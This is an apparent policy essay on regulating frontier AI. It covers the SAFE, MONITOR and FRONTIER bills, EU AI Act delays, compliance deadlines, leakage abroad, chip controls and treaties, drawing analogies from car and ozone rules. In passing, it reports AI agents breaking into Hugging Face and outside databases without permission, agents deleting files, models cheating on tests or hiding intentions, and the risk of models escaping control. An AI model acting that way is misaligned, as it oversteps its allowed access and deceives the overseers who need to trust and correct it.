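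Such a law can start immediately and doesn't write a bad test into the statute. But a company can follow a weak plan and pass an audit that checks only whether it did so. On its own, the approach is unlikely to force companies to develop anything new, because they will rarely promise what they don't know how to do. It is more valuable for collecting the measurements that a later limit would need. California did not have to know the right exhaust limit before it began testing cars. Similarly, a legislature could require every developer to publish its cheating rate on a common test long before it set a maximum.

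Stanovsky and colleagues would regulate how models are used instead of testing them before release. In high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, a human expert would have to stay involved, and auditors would examine what the system did in practice. Low-risk uses would need only warnings. This approach is sensible for a hospital, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it were in a developer's own test and had no use that a regulator could have classified.

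Clark and Hadfield propose to leave the testing to licensed private regulators. The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident. Every developer would have to hire a private regulator, which would decide how to achieve that outcome. Competition would give these regulators a reason to invent better and cheaper tests than an agency could. The government could withdraw the license of any regulator that failed to deliver the outcome. Unlike the certification schemes in Ohio and Connecticut, this system would not let developers opt out.

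Clark and Hadfield themselves name two cases as warnings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies, paid by the sellers, gave their top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed. Boeing's own employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX on the government's behalf, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. In each case the checker depended on the company it was checking, and the government found out too late. Clark and Hadfield are more hopeful about private certifiers of medical devices and the approved regulators of British lawyers.

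The difference may lie partly in how soon failure becomes visible. A government can judge a private regulator of AI agents by how often its clients' agents delete files or break into other people's systems, if companies must report these incidents. It could replace a lax regulator within a year or two. The government would have no such record for a catastrophe that has never happened, so every private regulator would look equally successful until one failed.

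## Would an AI requirement bind, and in time?

Even a good safety test changes little if companies expect the government to drop the requirement, or if it takes effect after they have replaced the models legislators had in mind. So far, American law mainly requires AI developers to describe their safety practices, so they have had little to resist. In the first week of December 2026, members of Congress published two bills that would go much further, though most of the stricter one would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

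### What the law compels now

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. Leading developers were publishing these frameworks before any state required them, so these laws mostly codify existing practice.

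AEI thinks regulation should start with transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Ziosi writes that a government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits leaves people exposed. California chose to collect evidence first, and that evidence is arriving quickly. In the year after the state's law passed, models exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission.

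The three state laws largely don't require a developer's safety practices to be adequate, since a developer with a weak framework can comply by following it. The EU's AI Act does, at least on paper. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models create, and to maintain adequate cybersecurity. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue. But the Act doesn't specify how much risk may remain, and the code of practice that most large developers signed lets each of them propose its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Act will therefore force a company to do something new only if officials reject its criteria.

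The EU has been less firm about the duties it set for AI in "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, and a year later for AI built into products like medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the first deadline. The Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. Congress kept interim limits in force when it delayed the exhaust limits, but the EU set no interim version of the high-risk duties. The delay let slower companies put off costs that rivals who had prepared on time had already paid.

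The US executive branch has moved faster than Congress. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan describe a June executive order that invited developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review. But that month the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models under an export law, which the Office of Congressman Lieu points out is an awkward tool for the purpose. By December the administration was in practice approving releases. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a licensing law would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. They also report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

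That deadline will probably work, since a company that needs approval for its next model has good reason to cooperate. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to do little more to comply, because they already have outside evaluators. But Congress has passed no law requiring these audits, so a president could drop the demand as quietly as Nixon stopped the airbag rule.

### Three bills in Congress

Three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan, a Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she first wrote with Obernolte, a Republican.

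| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Standard | Safety standards that the government sets | Government approval before an advanced model's release | No binding federal standard |
| How the government can stop a model | The Commerce Secretary can block its release | The regulator can refuse approval | The Commerce Secretary can issue an emergency order (July version) |
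| Formal Republican backing | One sponsor | None | None |

An independent verification organization is a private body that the government licenses to check developers. SAFE's evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and before its release. Testing before internal use matters because the break-in at Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was still testing.

The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version of her bill shows how much can depend on a definition. The private checkers would assess whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This is a kind of adequacy test, but it allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. A model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits would pass with a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is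 only $10 billion. Exhaust limits didn't let a car emit more because its owner found it especially useful.

Coverage is another weakness. The July version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the summary says officials could raise that threshold but mentions no power to lower it. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a developer could match a model at the threshold after 18 months with about 3.5 × 10²⁵ calculations. The law would then exempt models as dangerous as the ones that prompted the threshold.

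The bills also differ in what happens when officials do nothing. Under MONITOR, a company couldn't release an advanced model without approval, so delay would hurt the company. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a release would go ahead unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent risk of catastrophe. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophe partly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. A first order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. ARI objected that this approach left developers to decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat. The Clean Air Act worked more like MONITOR, because its strict limit applied unless a company proved that it needed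 more time.

Khan notes in a commentary on the OpenAI proposal that a check before release binds only to the extent that the federal center has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. If a licensing agency is short of staff, it will delay safe models too, and companies will press Congress to let those models through.

### Which provisions would force technology

Much of what these bills require already exists somewhere in the industry. The leading developers already publish frameworks, report incidents and admit outside evaluators, though a legal duty would keep them from abandoning these practices. MONITOR's approval process would mostly require checks and waiting. It would force developers to invent something new only if the regulator rejected models for lacking a safeguard that nobody had built.

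SAFE could force developers to create new technology, depending on where officials set its standards. For example, developers could meet a 5% ceiling on cheating with existing technology, but would need new technology to meet a 0.1% ceiling. The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Today a developer could meet a modest level by having people review an agent's work. As agents produce more than people can read, meeting the same requirement might take tools that don't exist yet.

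The bill's most unusual provision would let the center make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the computing power and other inputs they use. Hashim and colleagues write that, together with the oversight power, this would in effect allow the center to ban fully automated AI research. None of the car rules did anything like this. The provision could give researchers longer to find a safer technology before the next jump in capability, though it doesn't require one.

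A separate bipartisan bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. This is close to current practice for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. Nobody knows how to guarantee a shutdown for a model that has copied itself elsewhere or that outsiders have downloaded. The bill could codify what developers already do or force them to develop new technology, depending on which of these cases it covers.

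### Rules that bind the wrong company

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* found, using a formal model, that weak requirements can make products less safe if they bind only the specialist companies that adapt an AI model. The regulator first sets the requirements, with penalties strict enough to make everyone comply. The AI model's developer then decides how much to invest, and a specialist builds on the developer's work, sells the product and gives the developer a fixed share of the revenue.

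A hypothetical example shows why the rule can backfire. Suppose that without a rule the developer supplies six units of safety and the specialist adds two, for a total of eight. The developer supplies six because if it supplied only four, the specialist would add just one, and the worse product would earn less for both. Now suppose a rule requires the specialist to bring the total to seven. The developer can cut its contribution to four and leave the specialist to supply the other three. Safety falls from eight to seven, and the specialist pays more. Requiring the specialist to reach nine would avoid this, as would requiring the developer to supply at least six.

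The model assumes that safety is a single quantity and that a specialist can always add what is missing, for a price. But a hospital that buys a frontier AI model can't retrain it to stop hiding its intentions, so the hospital might stop using it instead. The model also leaves out lawsuits and damage to the developer's reputation. The size of the effect is therefore unknown, but developers would plausibly do less to make their products safe if the law made their customers responsible for safety.

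This is a warning for proposals, like that of Stanovsky and colleagues, to regulate how companies use models instead of the models themselves. Europe currently has the opposite arrangement, since its duties for model developers apply while its high-risk duties, which fall mostly on companies further down the chain, are postponed. The July version of FRONTIER was riskier because it would have stopped states from adding duties for developers on audits, transparency and incident reports, but left them free to regulate the businesses that use AI. If the federal duties had proved weak, states could have responded mainly with the kind of rules that backfire.

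### Is 18 months too long or too short?

| Requirement | Time allowed before it took effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust limits, 1970 | About 3½ years | Final hydrocarbon limit applied in 1980 |
| Airbag rule, 1970 | 2 years 8 months | A revived rule began to apply in 1986 |
| Stability control, 2007 | About 1½ years for the first stage | Industry already planned most of it |
| Automatic braking, 2024 | About 5 years | NHTSA has proposed 2 more |
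| SAFE AI Act, most duties | 18 months | Draft |
| White House deadline for auditors | About a month | Due December 31, 2026 |

Most of SAFE would not apply for 18 months. That is short for a car rule, about as long as carmakers had to begin installing stability control, which many of them were already selling. But it is a long time in AI, and Hashim and colleagues call the wait the bill's biggest problem. Anthropic's Fable 5 was in use by June 2026, and Fable 5.2 followed in November. At that pace, a developer would replace its best model at least three times during the wait. At its recent pace, Epoch AI's index would rise about 21 points in 18 months, roughly four times Fable 5.2's lead at release.

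Developers can also comply faster than carmakers, who needed years for a significant design change because they had to retool factories and order parts. Anthropic made its misuse classifiers far cheaper to run in roughly a year. Once a safeguard works, a developer can add it to a model that millions of people already use, whereas car-safety equipment takes decades to reach every car on the road because people have to buy new cars to get it. Six months would probably be enough time to comply with requirements for filters, monitoring and audits.

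A deadline is harder to enforce when meeting it depends on unsolved research. Congress could set a date for cleaner exhaust because chemists knew which reactions they needed. The workplace lead rule fell short because the smelting methods it relied on never became available. If a law required proof by a certain date that a model would not try to escape human control, the deadline might pass before anyone had a way to prove it. Officials would then have to stop frontier releases or postpone the rule. Companies that expected a postponement would have little reason to work on the problem.

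AI may also shorten the research. Ziosi describes striking advances in mathematics and coding in the year after California passed its law, so researchers with good models may be able to meet a deadline that looks unrealistic without them. But such models also speed up capabilities research, and it would be reckless to count on safety research benefiting more.

The danger from AI also grows during a delay. Delaying the exhaust limits by a year meant another year of roughly the same smog, whereas in a year AI developers will have more capable models. For the unsolved problems, legislators could therefore tie the requirement to capability instead of a date. A developer might have to show a certain level of control over a model before training one above a set capability level, however long that took. SAFE's power to limit growth in capabilities could support such a rule. The regulator would still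 need trustworthy measures of both capability and control, and it has neither for the worst risks.

### Would companies believe the date?

A company comparing costs will prepare for a deadline if it thinks the chance that the deadline holds is greater than *C*/*P*, where *C* is the cost of preparing and *P* is the cost of being caught unprepared. Suppose preparing costs $300 million. The July version of FRONTIER set an ordinary fine of up to $1 million per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year would cost at most $365 million. The company would prepare only if it thought the deadline had at least an 82% chance of holding. The fine for defying an emergency order was up to $10 million a day, which over a year lowers the required chance to about 8%.

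These fines are small next to the revenue of the largest developers. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in $137 million a day, so the ordinary fine would cost it 0.7% of revenue. The 1970 Clean Air Act allowed a fine of up to $10,000 for each illegal car, about twice the average price of a new car in 1975, so no carmaker could profit by paying it. But carmakers knew that such a harsh penalty would be hard to use against a whole industry.

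Blocking a single model hurts a rich company more than a daily fine does, and a government could do it more easily than it could close a car factory, because the company would keep selling its older models and customers who wanted something newer could switch to a rival that had met the requirement. The threat is less believable if every developer fails at once. In that case, a narrow suspension clause would help, with one extension of fixed length and an interim standard. Officials should judge each company separately, so that the one that has done least can't win more time for the rest.

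For a deadline to be credible, the regulator must also be ready for it. The July version of FRONTIER gave a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write three sets of rules, including those for licensing the private checkers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the bill created this official in one line of its definitions. NHTSA needed about as long to finish its stability-control rule, even though its staff was experienced and engineers had already defined the technology. ARI expected the market for private checkers to take years to develop.

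Congress avoided most of this problem in 1970 by writing the exhaust limits into the Act. It can't yet do that for the worst AI risks, but it could write a fallback that applies if the regulator is late. The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984 did this by banning companies from burying toxic waste unless the EPA set treatment standards by certain dates. That gave industry a reason to want the standards finished. An AI law could similarly require every developer to match the safety results that at least two rivals had already published if the regulator missed its date.

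The hardest condition to meet is support from both parties. The Senate passed its version of the 1970 Act by 73 votes to none, so carmakers could not expect the next election to free them from its requirements. SAFE has one Republican sponsor. In September 2026 John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was working on a bill with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

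The Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Federal proposals have changed quickly on this point. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June draft from Obernolte and Trahan that would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. The override in their July bill had no end date. None of the December bills overrides stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling". A September letter from ARI (2026) had asked the Senate for the same thing, and its signers ranged from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

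Winning enough Republican votes to make a federal deadline last may require some limit on state laws. If so, when that limit takes effect matters as much as what it covers. ARI complained that the July bill would have overridden state laws immediately, long before the federal system was working. A compromise could keep each state duty in force until the federal duty replacing it takes effect.

Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and members will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. If SAFE became law in July 2027, most of its duties would begin in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. A developer that disliked the standards could reasonably wait for the election before spending much on them, as carmakers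 did with automatic braking. If the easier duties began within six months, developers would have less reason to wait. By the election, several companies would have paid to comply and would have a reason to oppose letting their rivals avoid the same expense.

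## Would AI development move to countries without the requirement?

A law that takes effect on time could still achieve little if AI companies moved abroad or their customers switched to foreign models. Economists who study pollution call this leakage, and they measure it as the increase in harm a rule causes abroad divided by the reduction at home. If a rule cuts a country's emissions by 100 tons and causes 20 more tons elsewhere, leakage is 20%, and global emissions still fall by 80 tons. At 100% leakage, the rule doesn't reduce global emissions at all, and above 100% it increases them, which can happen if production moves somewhere dirtier.

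Winter and Bullock warn in *Radical Optionality* that overly restrictive rules could drive AI development to places with less oversight. Nobody has a good estimate of how much would move, because the AI laws passed so far are too mild to have driven many companies away. The best evidence on relocation comes from industries that burn a lot of fuel.

### How much heavy industry moves

A steelmaker that has to pay for its carbon emissions can lose customers to a foreign rival that doesn't. It can also build its next plant in a "pollution haven", a country whose weak rules attract dirty industry. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed 64 studies of carbon markets, in which companies need a permit for each ton they emit. In 25 studies that used models to predict leakage, the rate ranged from −8% to 90% and averaged 27%. (A negative rate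 means that emissions fell abroad too, for example because cleaner technology spread.)

Studies of trade records find less leakage. Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025), in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, estimated leakage for 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries. The median was about 3%, but the average was 14% because rates were much higher in basic metals and in small open economies. A rough calculation in another OECD working paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, puts the share of emissions cuts from carbon prices that trade offset in cement and steel at 13%.

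Chen and colleagues pooled studies of what companies had actually done and found no statistically significant effect on trade in goods but a clear one on investment. Companies in carbon markets tended to expand outside them, even in China, where the carbon price in the trial markets was only about $5 a ton.

These figures are good enough to reject the claim that leakage usually cancels out a rule, but they are imprecise. The result for trade in goods comes from three studies, mostly of the early years of Europe's carbon market, when governments gave vulnerable industries free permits. Companies won't move to avoid a rule that costs them little, so those years are weak evidence about a strict rule. Models often assume that capital can't move between countries, so they leave out the investment leakage that later studies found.

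Electricity may be a better guide to AI than steel, because power crosses state lines by wire and an AI company can likewise serve distant customers over the internet. Chen and colleagues cite one modeling estimate that put leakage from California's carbon market at 45%.

### Why car rules leaked so little

American exhaust limits applied to every new car sold in the country, wherever it was built. Honda, Volvo and Saab had to comply to keep their American customers, and Ford could not have avoided the limits by moving a factory to Mexico. Carbon prices push more production to places without them because they usually apply where a company makes its product.

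Rules on sales can also spread to other countries, which the political scientist David Vogel called the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). Companies that have to meet a strict standard in a large, rich market may support the same standard at home, where it gives them an advantage over rivals that don't export. German carmakers, for example, were already building cars with converters for America when Germany pressed its neighbors for stricter limits in the 1980s.

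The law professor Anu Bradford makes a similar argument about the EU in *The Brussels Effect* (2020), but hers doesn't depend on other governments acting. Companies adopt the EU's rules worldwide when they can't afford to leave its market and making a separate version for other countries would cost too much.

Vogel's account works best for rules about products and much less well for rules about how companies make them. Bradford's doesn't hold where companies can cheaply make separate versions for different markets. California's stricter limits for 1975 pushed carmakers toward catalytic converters there, but Ford and Chrysler left them off some of the cars they sold in other states, and most new cars in Western Europe didn't need them until about 1993. A large market can therefore protect its own people decades before other countries follow. Both authors also rely heavily on cases in which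 a rule spread, so their accounts don't show how often rules fail to spread.

The evidence from AI is ambiguous. CSIS compared nine sets of American, European, international and company rules for frontier AI. All nine call for a published safety framework, a risk assessment and steps to reduce the risks. This similarity could be the Brussels effect, but companies had adopted many of these practices themselves, and CSIS describes governments and companies as influencing each other. Companies can also keep products out of a market. In 2024 Meta withheld a new image-interpreting model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

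### How the ozone treaty kept countries from staying out

Any country with a chemical industry could make CFCs, so the Montreal Protocol needed a way to stop production from moving to countries that hadn't signed. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing CFCs from nonmembers in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also agreed to discourage exports of CFC production technology and to list products that contained CFCs so they could ban those imports too. A nonmember could avoid the trade bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

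Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the threat of these bans changed what countries wanted to do. Suppose joining costs a country $50 million a year more than the country gains from a healthier ozone layer, and staying out costs it $1 million a year in lost trade for each country that has joined. It then saves $20 million by staying out if there are 30 members, but $30 million by joining if there are 80. Each new member makes joining more attractive for the rest, so there is a tipping point, which in this example is 50 members. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, caution that linking trade to a shared benefit creates a coordination game at best, in which countries can still get stuck below the tipping point, each waiting for others to join.

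The threat to cut off trade also had to be believable. Harsh punishments often aren't believable, because they hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett thinks this threat was, because members that cut off trade would also reduce leakage. He writes that members never had to carry it out.

Poorer countries also got help. They had easier limits at first but had to reach the same end point, and from 1990 a fund paid for by rich countries covered their costs. Rich countries had paid in $2.27 billion by July 2007. *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol*, a study by Duncan Brack, concludes that the trade terms contributed significantly to attracting members to the treaty. That is plausible, but the effect of the trade terms is hard to separate from that of the money, which arrived at about the same time.

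Membership in the Montreal Protocol didn't guarantee compliance. Production of CFC-11, a chemical used in foam manufacturing, should have ended worldwide in 2010. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka reported that emissions had risen by about 25% since 2012. The next year a team led by Matthew Rigby used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. China had belonged to the treaty since 1991, so the ban on trade with nonmembers didn't apply to it. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

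Scientists caught the offenders because CFC-11 drifts across borders and instruments can detect it. Training an AI model releases nothing so distinctive, so inspectors would have to track chips, electricity use or data-center records, which a government could hide more easily than a gas.

### Charging for carbon at the border

The EU now charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods instead of banning those goods. Since January 2026, the charge has covered iron and steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizers, hydrogen and electricity, according to S&P Global. Importers must buy certificates at the price that European producers pay for permits. The European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* gives €75.36 a ton for the first quarter of 2026. Once the charge is fully phased in, an importer would owe about €151 at that price for steel whose production released two tons of carbon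 dioxide.

It is too early to say how well this works. Importers already owe money for 2026, but they can't buy certificates until February 2027, and ICAP, an international forum on carbon markets, gives September 30, 2027 as the first deadline for handing them in. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, border charges and similar measures cut leakage by about nine percentage points, so most of it would remain.

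Exporters can also comply without reducing their emissions. *A guide to the EU CBAM* (Neder, 2026) estimates that Chinese exporters' goods would incur €1.385 billion a year in charges by 2034 if they were as carbon-intensive as the national average. If China sent the EU only its cleanest goods and sold the dirtier ones elsewhere, the bill would fall by 78% to €303 million, and higher European prices would leave the exporters €147 million better off. This would be fairly easy, because the goods now covered account for only 0.8% of China's flat steel production.

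The EU is trying to close another gap, which lets manufacturers avoid the carbon charge on steel by importing finished parts made from it. On December 1, 2026, negotiators provisionally agreed to extend the charge to 417 such products from 2028 (The News International, *EU Council and Parliament reach deal to expand carbon border fee*, 2026). The EU also gives credit for carbon prices that producers have paid abroad, and its new rules explicitly include Turkey's carbon market, according to *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026).

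### Selling AI in a regulated market

The simplest approach for AI would be to copy the car rules and require any developer selling access to a frontier model in the United States or the EU to meet the standard, wherever it trained the model. A developer that moved to another country would still have to comply to sell to customers in those markets.

Whether the benefit spread further would depend on the safeguard. A developer can turn a filter on for American users and off for everyone else at almost no cost, much as China could send its cleanest steel to Europe. A safer way of training is harder to limit to one market. At the prices used earlier, a second training run at Google's proposed threshold would cost about $140 million, so most developers would probably sell the safer model everywhere. But some safety training happens late in the process and costs much less, and developers could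 do that part differently for each market.

A carbon border charge would be hard to copy for AI. It is calculated by multiplying tons of carbon by a price, and officials have no comparable measure of the danger in a model's answers.

### Conditions on chips and cloud computing

Frontier models need huge numbers of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Governments could bar these companies, and the cloud providers that rent out the chips, from supplying developers that don't meet a safety standard.

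In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed something stricter, a treaty whose members would make cloud providers block any training run above 10²⁴ calculations. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold that Google now proposes for regulation. Members would also keep a directory of chips and deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that refused to join or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues cite researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that probably only about 30 organizations in the world could gather enough computing power for a leading model, which is few enough to inspect.

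They concede that chip controls may become less effective as developers learn to build capable models with less computing power. If controls limited a country to a tenth of the computing power needed for today's best model, and the amount needed halved every year, the country could match that model in about 3.3 years (log₂ 10). The delay is useful only if somebody uses it to make AI safer.

Recent events also cast doubt on how well governments can track chips. Commerce Department investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, of smuggling Nvidia's chips into China, but their inquiry suddenly stopped, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reports that Democrats are now examining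 whether Nvidia's contacts with the department influenced the inquiry. A House investigation is examining whether chips reached China through Megaspeed, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia under fire*. Both the smuggling and Nvidia's influence on the inquiry remain allegations.

In November, 15 national security and AI policy experts asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after seeing evidence of smuggling (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026)). CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that both companies are Chinese-owned. Some such companies have since leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A control that checks only where Nvidia ships a chip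 would miss these deals, so governments would need to know who owns and who rents each large cluster of chips.

Even if today's chip controls were perfectly enforced, they wouldn't make Chinese AI safer. In their letter, the experts object to smuggling because it threatens America's lead. The ozone treaty, by contrast, let a country trade again once it met the limits. Chip controls would work more like the treaty if a Chinese developer could obtain chips by accepting inspections and a safety standard, but the United States would have to give up some of its advantage.

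### Mutual recognition and treaty terms

Governments that require similar tests could accept one another's results, much as the EU gives credit for Turkey's carbon price. This would spare developers from repeating the same audit in every country and give other governments a reason to adopt the standard. The shared requirements CSIS found are a starting point, but the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than the American state laws, so an American audit wouldn't cover everything the EU requires. Developers would also seek out the most lenient regulator that the others recognized, so participating governments would need the right to recheck a model and to stop recognizing any regulator that became lax.

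A treaty could go further and ban trade in chips, cloud computing and frontier models with countries that stayed out. A ban on goods made using a nonmember's AI would probably fail, because customs officers couldn't tell which model had been used to design a drug, for example. The ozone treaty's members considered a similar ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, and experts found that it was not feasible.

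Poorer countries would again want something in return. Hausenloy and colleagues propose an international laboratory that would share its benefits, such as medical discoveries, among all members. Cheap access to approved models might attract countries that have no frontier developer, but China has several and would want more.

### Three hard cases

| Tool | Foreign open-weight model | Chinese developer selling online | Model used only inside a foreign company |
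|---|---|---|---|
| Market-access rule | Can bind businesses that use it, but hardly people who download it | Binds in the regulated market | Doesn't apply |
| Chip and cloud conditions | Can limit training, but not copying afterward | Bind if the developer needs foreign chips | Bind if the company needs foreign chips |
| Mutual recognition | Helps if its home country tests models before release | Helps if China has a comparable standard | Helps if the home country tests models before internal use |
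| Treaty | Works if its home country joins and complies | Works if China joins and complies | Works if inspectors can get inside |

Open-weight models are files that can be copied across borders, and no government can recall the copies. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by some months. If American law kept a dangerous ability out of American products, a model with that ability might therefore still be free to download within a year. The table suggests that only the developer's own government or chip suppliers could do much to prevent this, and they would have to act before the model's release.

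A market-access rule doesn't reach a model that a company uses only internally, because the model has no customers. An ordinary domestic law can cover American companies, as the SAFE bill would by requiring tests before internal use. Short of a treaty, control over chips is probably the only way to influence a foreign company or a government building a model for its own military.

### Is one large market enough?

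Those who think regulators have leverage point out that few developers would give up American and European customers, and that frontier models are still hard to build without chips from a handful of companies. They can add that safeguards need not slow the leaders much. By the rough conversion used earlier, an 8% alignment tax means a delay of about six weeks, which is shorter than China's lag.

Pessimists reply that one capable defector would defeat the purpose, because a single uncontrolled system could harm people everywhere. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted a worldwide ban for this reason. American companies could also lose their lead during a long pause to developers whom American law doesn't bind.

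The optimists are probably right about companies that sell models for profit, but the pessimists are probably right about governments that want the most powerful model for themselves. A government doesn't need customers, and it may be willing to pay smugglers' prices for chips. But if followers learn from the leaders' models, slowing the leaders would slow the followers too, so the lead is less fragile than it looks. Safety methods can also spread. Chen and colleagues describe Japanese companies that cut emissions at plants both inside and outside the local carbon markets. Similarly, if a developer publishes a cheap safeguard, its rivals could adopt it.

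### How far AI resembles emissions

Ozone-depleting chemicals do the same damage wherever companies release them, as the OECD notes, so every ton avoided helps even if some countries refuse to act. Many AI harms add up in the same way. If a rule halves the number of files that agents wrongly delete at companies serving 80% of users, the total falls by 40%, less any harm that shifts to countries without the rule.

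The same reasoning can apply to a catastrophic accident. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance a year of causing one, independently of the others. The chance of at least one accident is 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵). If a rule cuts the risk to 0.2% at four of them, the total falls to 2.8%. Now suppose the fifth, which doesn't follow the rule, gains customers and hurries, and its risk rises to 3%. Leakage is then about 14%, because the fifth developer's risk has risen by one percentage point while the other four's has fallen by a combined 7.2 points. The total risk is 3.8%, most of it from the fifth developer, which is still much lower than the 9.6% without the rule.

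Deliberate misuse is different, because attackers will use whichever model has no filters. A requirement that covers only some developers still helps while the unfiltered model is less capable than the others. If it lags by six months, defenders have six months to fix the software flaws that the leading models can find, or to prepare for the attacks those models could assist. After that, the protection depends on what the developer of the unfiltered model does.
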